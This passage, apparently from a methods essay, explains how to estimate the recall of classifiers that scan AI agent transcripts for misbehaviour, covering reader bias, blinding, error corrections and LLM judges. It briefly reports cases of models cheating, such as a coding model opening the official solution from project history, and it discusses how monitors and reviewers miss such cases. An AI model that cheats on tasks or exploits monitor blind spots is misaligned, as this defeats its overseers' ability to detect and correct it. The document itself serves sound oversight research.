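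Trained professionals also miss more when targets are rare, though the effect may be smaller. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to a hospital's ordinary screening work. They spread them over nine months so that the share of cancers stayed at about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a single session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed during ordinary screening were found by all six. The later session was obviously a test, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. Using the corresponding catch rates of 88% and 70% in the running example would raise the estimate only from 80% to 83%.

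Researchers have found the same pattern in searches for skin lesions, driving hazards and weapons in baggage, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people demand more evidence before reporting a rare target, while their ability to distinguish targets from other items does not reliably change. Most of the rare targets appeared 2% to 5% of the time. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average shift may be exaggerated.

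Requiring more evidence reduces false positives but increases misses. Suppose the strength of the evidence a reader sees follows one bell curve for harmless transcripts and another for positives, with the same width and means 3.3 standard deviations apart. A reader who accepts a false-positive rate of 5% catches 95% of positives. The same reader would catch 58% at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, and 34% at 1 in 10,000.

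It is uncertain how far these experiments apply to transcripts. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, and transcript readers seldom get such feedback. Without it, the effect can even reverse when people sort ambiguous items, so that they include more borderline items in a category as it becomes rarer. Reading a transcript involves both searching and sorting. A reader might overlook a deleted file in the middle of a long agent run and begin to count mild exaggeration as deception, so both kinds of error could become more common in the unflagged sample.

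Readers may also miss rare behaviours because their attention drifts. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses of rare targets to this, based on an experiment with 60 people (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). If the same is true of transcripts, shorter reading sessions might reduce these misses.

The classifier's output can also influence readers. A flag often comes with an explanation that points to the suspicious step, which makes a flagged positive easier to recognise. In one transcript that Mohl and colleagues describe, the scanner cited the exact message in which a coding model had opened the official solution in the project's history. Someone reading the whole transcript without that citation could easily miss the message.

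Seeing a classifier's output helps reviewers find the positives it flagged but not the ones it missed, and they may read a transcript less carefully if they know the classifier found nothing in it. The reviewers who labelled Mohl and colleagues' test transcripts could see the scanners' output. The researchers say that some flaws would have been difficult or impossible for reviewers to identify unaided, and they warn that the reviewers may have missed others. If those misses are concentrated among unflagged transcripts, the scanners' true recall is lower than the published estimates.

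The bias can also lower the estimate, because reviewers may grow careless with flagged transcripts after many false alarms. If the true recall is 80% and reviewers catch 80% of flagged positives and 95% of unflagged ones, they will estimate a recall of 77%.

### Unclear definitions

Even careful readers will disagree if the definition doesn't settle whether a transcript counts. Mohl and colleagues show how much the cut-off matters by scoring their ground-truth access scanners twice on 298 development transcripts, once counting only grades of at least 2 (a clear violation) as positive and once also counting grades of 1 (potential evidence). Each time, they applied the same cut-off to the scanners and the human graders.

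| Grade that counts | Positives | GPT-5.4 recall | Sonnet 4.6 recall | GPT-5.4 false-positive rate | Sonnet 4.6 false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or above | 32 | 53% | 47% | 7% | 5% |
| 1 or above | 63 | 59% | 54% | 23% | 31% |

Recall rose with the broader definition here, but it can also fall. Suppose the running example contains 1,500 borderline transcripts besides the 500 clear positives, and the classifier flags 600 of the borderline ones. If borderline cases count, the classifier flags 1,000 of 2,000 positives, so its recall is 50% instead of 80%. The worst mistake would be to use the narrow definition for flagged transcripts and the broad one for unflagged transcripts. Readers would then count 400 true finds and 1,000 missed cases, which gives a recall of 29%.

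Mohl and colleagues report that their graders often had reasonable disagreements about what qualified. In one cybersecurity task, the tested model used a secret key that it apparently remembered from training. Neither the grader nor the two scanners could clearly classify this as improper access to the answer or fair use of public information. Intentional misalignment is especially hard to judge from a single transcript, because the same insecure line of code could be sabotage or a mistake.

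A written rule can settle borderline cases that rereading the transcript can't. Whoever runs the search should decide how to treat common borderline cases before reading begins, and review earlier labels if the rule changes. Readers can also record a grade instead of a yes or no, which allows separate recall figures for clear cases and for all cases. In the example, reporting 80% for clear cases and 50% for all cases is more informative than reporting either number alone.

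### Blind reading

Readers are blind if they don't know whether the classifier flagged a transcript. To blind them, whoever prepares the sample mixes flagged and unflagged transcripts and removes the classifier's scores and explanations. The lawyers in Blair and Maron's study worked this way when they rated documents the searches had missed. Mixing also gives readers a single base rate, so if the rarity of the behaviour makes them stricter, it affects flagged and unflagged transcripts alike.

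Evidence for blinding comes from studies in which radiologists re-examine old mammograms that other radiologists had called normal. Evans and colleagues report that estimates of the share of cancers missed in the first reading range from 10% to 35%, depending partly on whether the reviewing radiologist knows about the later diagnosis.

Blinded readers lose useful explanations and find fewer positives. If they catch 60% of positives in both sets, estimated recall stays at 80% on average, but the estimate is less precise because they find fewer of the cases the classifier missed. Readers can get both benefits by recording a blind label for the recall estimate and then reading the explanation to decide whether anyone needs to act.

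Blinding does not make the two catch rates equal if readers tend to miss the same kinds of cases as the classifier. Suppose that 320 of the 400 true finds are obvious but only 10 of the 100 missed cases are. A blind reader who recognises 95% of obvious cases and 40% of subtle ones would count 336 true finds and about 46 missed cases, and estimate recall at 88%.

### Second readings and several readers

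The quickest way to remove false positives is to reread every missed case that readers report in the unflagged sample. The reader who is wrong on 1 in 1,000 harmless transcripts reports about 11 missed cases in a sample of 10,000, so checking them at five minutes each takes less than an hour. In a stratified sample, the cases reported among low-score transcripts matter most. The earlier sample of 8,000 low-score transcripts would contain about eight false positives, each with a weight of 119, so together they would add about 950 missed cases to the estimate.

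The same transcripts may mislead both the first and second readers. If the second reader wrongly accepts a fifth of the false cases, about 200 false cases remain after scaling up to the whole unflagged set, and estimated recall is 57%. Better evidence, such as records of which files an agent changed, may help more than a third reader. The second reader may also reject some genuine cases, so the positives among the flagged transcripts need the same check.

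Mohl and colleagues assumed no false positives when they planned their sample sizes, because people would verify every reported violation. They note that a fully automated search would need a much larger sample. Such a search also couldn't rule out violation rates lower than its false-positive rate.

A second reading of reported positives can't recover the positives that the first reader overlooked. Finding those requires several people to read the same transcripts. If three readers each catch 70% of positives and their errors are independent, together they will catch 97%, but a majority vote will catch only 78%. Checking every transcript that any reader reports is therefore better than taking a vote. But if all three overlook the same fifth of the positives, no way of combining their labels can catch more than 80%.

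Reading 10,000 transcripts three times takes as long as reading 30,000 once. In the running example, 10,000 unflagged transcripts contain only about one positive, so reading the larger sample once is usually the better use of time. Repeated reading becomes more worthwhile if readers overlook most of the positives in unflagged transcripts.

Planting confirmed positives among the unflagged transcripts can show whether readers recognise the cases the classifier missed. Agreement between readers is not evidence of this, because when 1,000 unflagged transcripts contain only 0.1 missed cases on average, two careless readers would agree that nearly all of them are harmless. If readers recognise 35 of 50 positives planted among 10,000 unflagged transcripts, their catch rate is about 70%, with a 95% interval of 55% to 82%. This estimate applies to real missed cases only if the planted ones are as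 hard to recognise, so the best ones to plant are missed cases confirmed in earlier searches.

The planted cases also raise the share of positives among the transcripts readers see from 0.01% to 0.5%, but this may not improve their attention much. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare, as difficult to mitigate. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven attempts by Wolfe and others to reduce it. Only bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, improved detection, and they also increased false alarms.

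### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If a reader's error rates are known, a formula published by Rogan and Gladen in 1978 can correct for them. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, review how it works. Let p be the true share of positives among the unflagged transcripts. The reader correctly reports a share s₀ of them and wrongly reports a share h of the rest, so

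reported share = s₀ × p + h × (1 − p).

Solving for p gives

p = (reported share − h) / (s₀ − h).

Suppose s₀ is 80% and h is 0.1% in the running example. The reader would report 0.108% of the unflagged set as missed cases. The formula gives (0.00108 − 0.001) / 0.799, or about 0.0101%, which is the true elusion rate.

In a real sample, however, the formula subtracts one number from another that is nearly equal. The reader would report an average of about 10.8 cases in 10,000 unflagged transcripts, and the formula would subtract 10 as false. Chance can easily move the reported number by three in either direction. Fourteen reports would give a corrected count of about 495 missed cases and a recall of 45%, while seven would give a count of about −370, which is impossible. Even if the reader's error rates were known exactly, the estimated number of missed cases would fall below zero 36% of the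 time.

In practice, the labels' error rates have to be estimated. If the false-positive rate h is 0.10% but the researcher believes it is 0.11%, the corrected number of missed cases falls from 100 to −24, even with an unlimited sample. Telling these two values apart would take hundreds of thousands of transcripts known to be harmless.

Edwards and colleagues give an example of this uncertainty. In a study in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. Correcting for the test's errors reduced the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance came from the false-positive rate, which the researchers estimated from one false positive among 32 people without HIV.

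A 2020 survey of Covid-19 antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, caused a public dispute over the same problem. Of the 3,330 people tested, 50 (1.5%) tested positive. The test's false-positive rate was estimated at about 0.5%, which would make about 17 of those results false, but if the rate were 1.5%, all 50 could be false. The researchers reported a prevalence of 2.75%, with an interval of 2.01% to 3.49%, after also adjusting for demographic differences. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) gives 1.89%, with an interval of 0.09% to 3.51%.

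*Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) found that its results agreed with the narrower intervals in later analyses only if the true false-positive rate was close to 0.5%. Cai, Ioannidis and colleagues warn in *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) that standard intervals, including bootstrap intervals, may be unreliable in this situation.

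The antibody survey's base rate was more than a hundred times the running example's elusion rate, so the correction can't replace a second reading of reported positives, which lowers h rather than estimating it. Once h is close to zero, the formula reduces to dividing the reported share by the catch rate, s₀. This still requires a good estimate of s₀, but it no longer involves subtracting nearly equal numbers.

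### Estimates without a perfect reference

Latent-class models estimate readers' error rates without treating anyone's labels as the truth. In the best-known version, which Hui and Walter published in 1980, two readers each label every transcript in two sets with different base rates. Each transcript is reported by both readers, only the first, only the second or neither. The counts of these four outcomes give three independent numbers per set, because the fourth follows from the total. The two sets therefore give six numbers, just enough to solve for six unknowns: each reader's catch rate and false-positive rate, and each set's base rate.

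This works only if each reader has the same error rates in both sets. Using the flagged and unflagged sets would assume that s₁ equals s₀, and the correction is needed because they may differ. This rules out those sets even though the share of positives is about 380 times as high in one as in the other. Transcripts from two months are more likely to satisfy the assumption, but both months will contain very few positives and may have similar base rates. The equations then provide almost no information about the catch rates.

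The readers' errors also have to be independent given the true label. If both readers tend to overlook the same subtle cases, the model overestimates their catch rates and underestimates the number of missed cases, as the Lincoln-Petersen formula does when two classifiers find the same cases.

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) does not assume that the judges' errors are independent. It works out every evaluation of the judges that is logically consistent with their answers, which gives a range of possibilities instead of a single estimate. For rare behaviour, the range is likely to be wide, because two judges who agree that a transcript is harmless may both be right or both be wrong.

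### Language models as reference readers

A language model can label many more transcripts than people can. People can then remove its false positives by checking the transcripts it flags, as with OpenAI's random 5%. The main danger is that the model misses the same positives as the classifier.

This danger is greatest when the reference reader is a second run of the same classifier. Mohl and colleagues found that repeated runs of their GPT-5.4 scanner agreed closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.74 (1 would be perfect agreement). If a second run flagged 95% of the true cases the first run found and 5% of those the first run missed, estimated recall would be 380 / 385, or 99%. The occasional disagreements between runs would come mostly from randomness, but they could make the second run look like an independent check.

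A different model can share the same weaknesses. Kim and colleagues tested language models as judges of other models' answers and found that each judge overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself. When the judge and the tested model made the same mistake, the judge marked the wrong answer as correct. Some judges especially overstated the accuracy of models from their own provider.

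Changing the type of judge may not prevent shared errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with specialised grading models. The language models repeated nearly all of one specialised model's confident errors, even when set to high effort. The paper lists several possible causes, including shared training and unstated grading conventions, but its data can't separate them.

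Several methods correct for a judge's errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the judge's catch rate and false-positive rate on a calibration set that people have also labelled, then uses these rates to correct the judge's results. Its confidence intervals account for the uncertainty from both the calibration set and the main sample.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate a model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, restricting the error rates to a range that is plausible given the human labels. The basic method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other unstratified methods. A stratified version reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, with the largest gains when human labels were scarce.

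These methods have little data to use when the behaviour is very rare. In the running example, a random calibration set of 1,000 transcripts would usually contain no positives. The method Shen and colleagues use would then narrow the judge's catch rate only to between 12.5% and 87.5%, which is just the middle 75% of all possible values. Like the other correction, it treats the human labels as the truth, so it can't remove human labelling errors.

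The error rates must also hold for the transcripts on which the judge is used. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends that researchers report whether they calibrated a judge separately for each model or shared one calibration between models, and justify sharing it if they did. When two models are nearly tied, even a modest remaining bias can make the wrong one appear better. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, one system seemed significantly better only because the analysis ignored errors that the judges shared. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure both the judges' accuracy and their shared errors.

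For recall, the trusted examples should include positives that the classifier missed, found by people or from user reports, not by the judge. Suppose a judge recognises 19 of 20 confirmed true finds but only 6 of 20 confirmed missed cases, giving catch rates of about 95% and 30%. If it were calibrated only on the true finds, it would appear to need almost no correction, but its uncorrected estimate of recall in the running example would be 93%. Dividing the 30 missed cases it reports by 30% gives the true number, 100, and a recall of 80%. With only 20 missed cases to test it on, however, its catch rate on them could be anywhere from 12% to 54%, which puts recall between about 61% and 88%.

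A language model is a better reference reader if it has evidence that the classifier lacked. A larger model with access to the full agent run may recognise a case that a small probe missed. Network or file records can reveal an action that the transcript omits. But if both models read the same shortened transcript, neither can recognise a violation in the part that was cut, and using a different reference model will not help.
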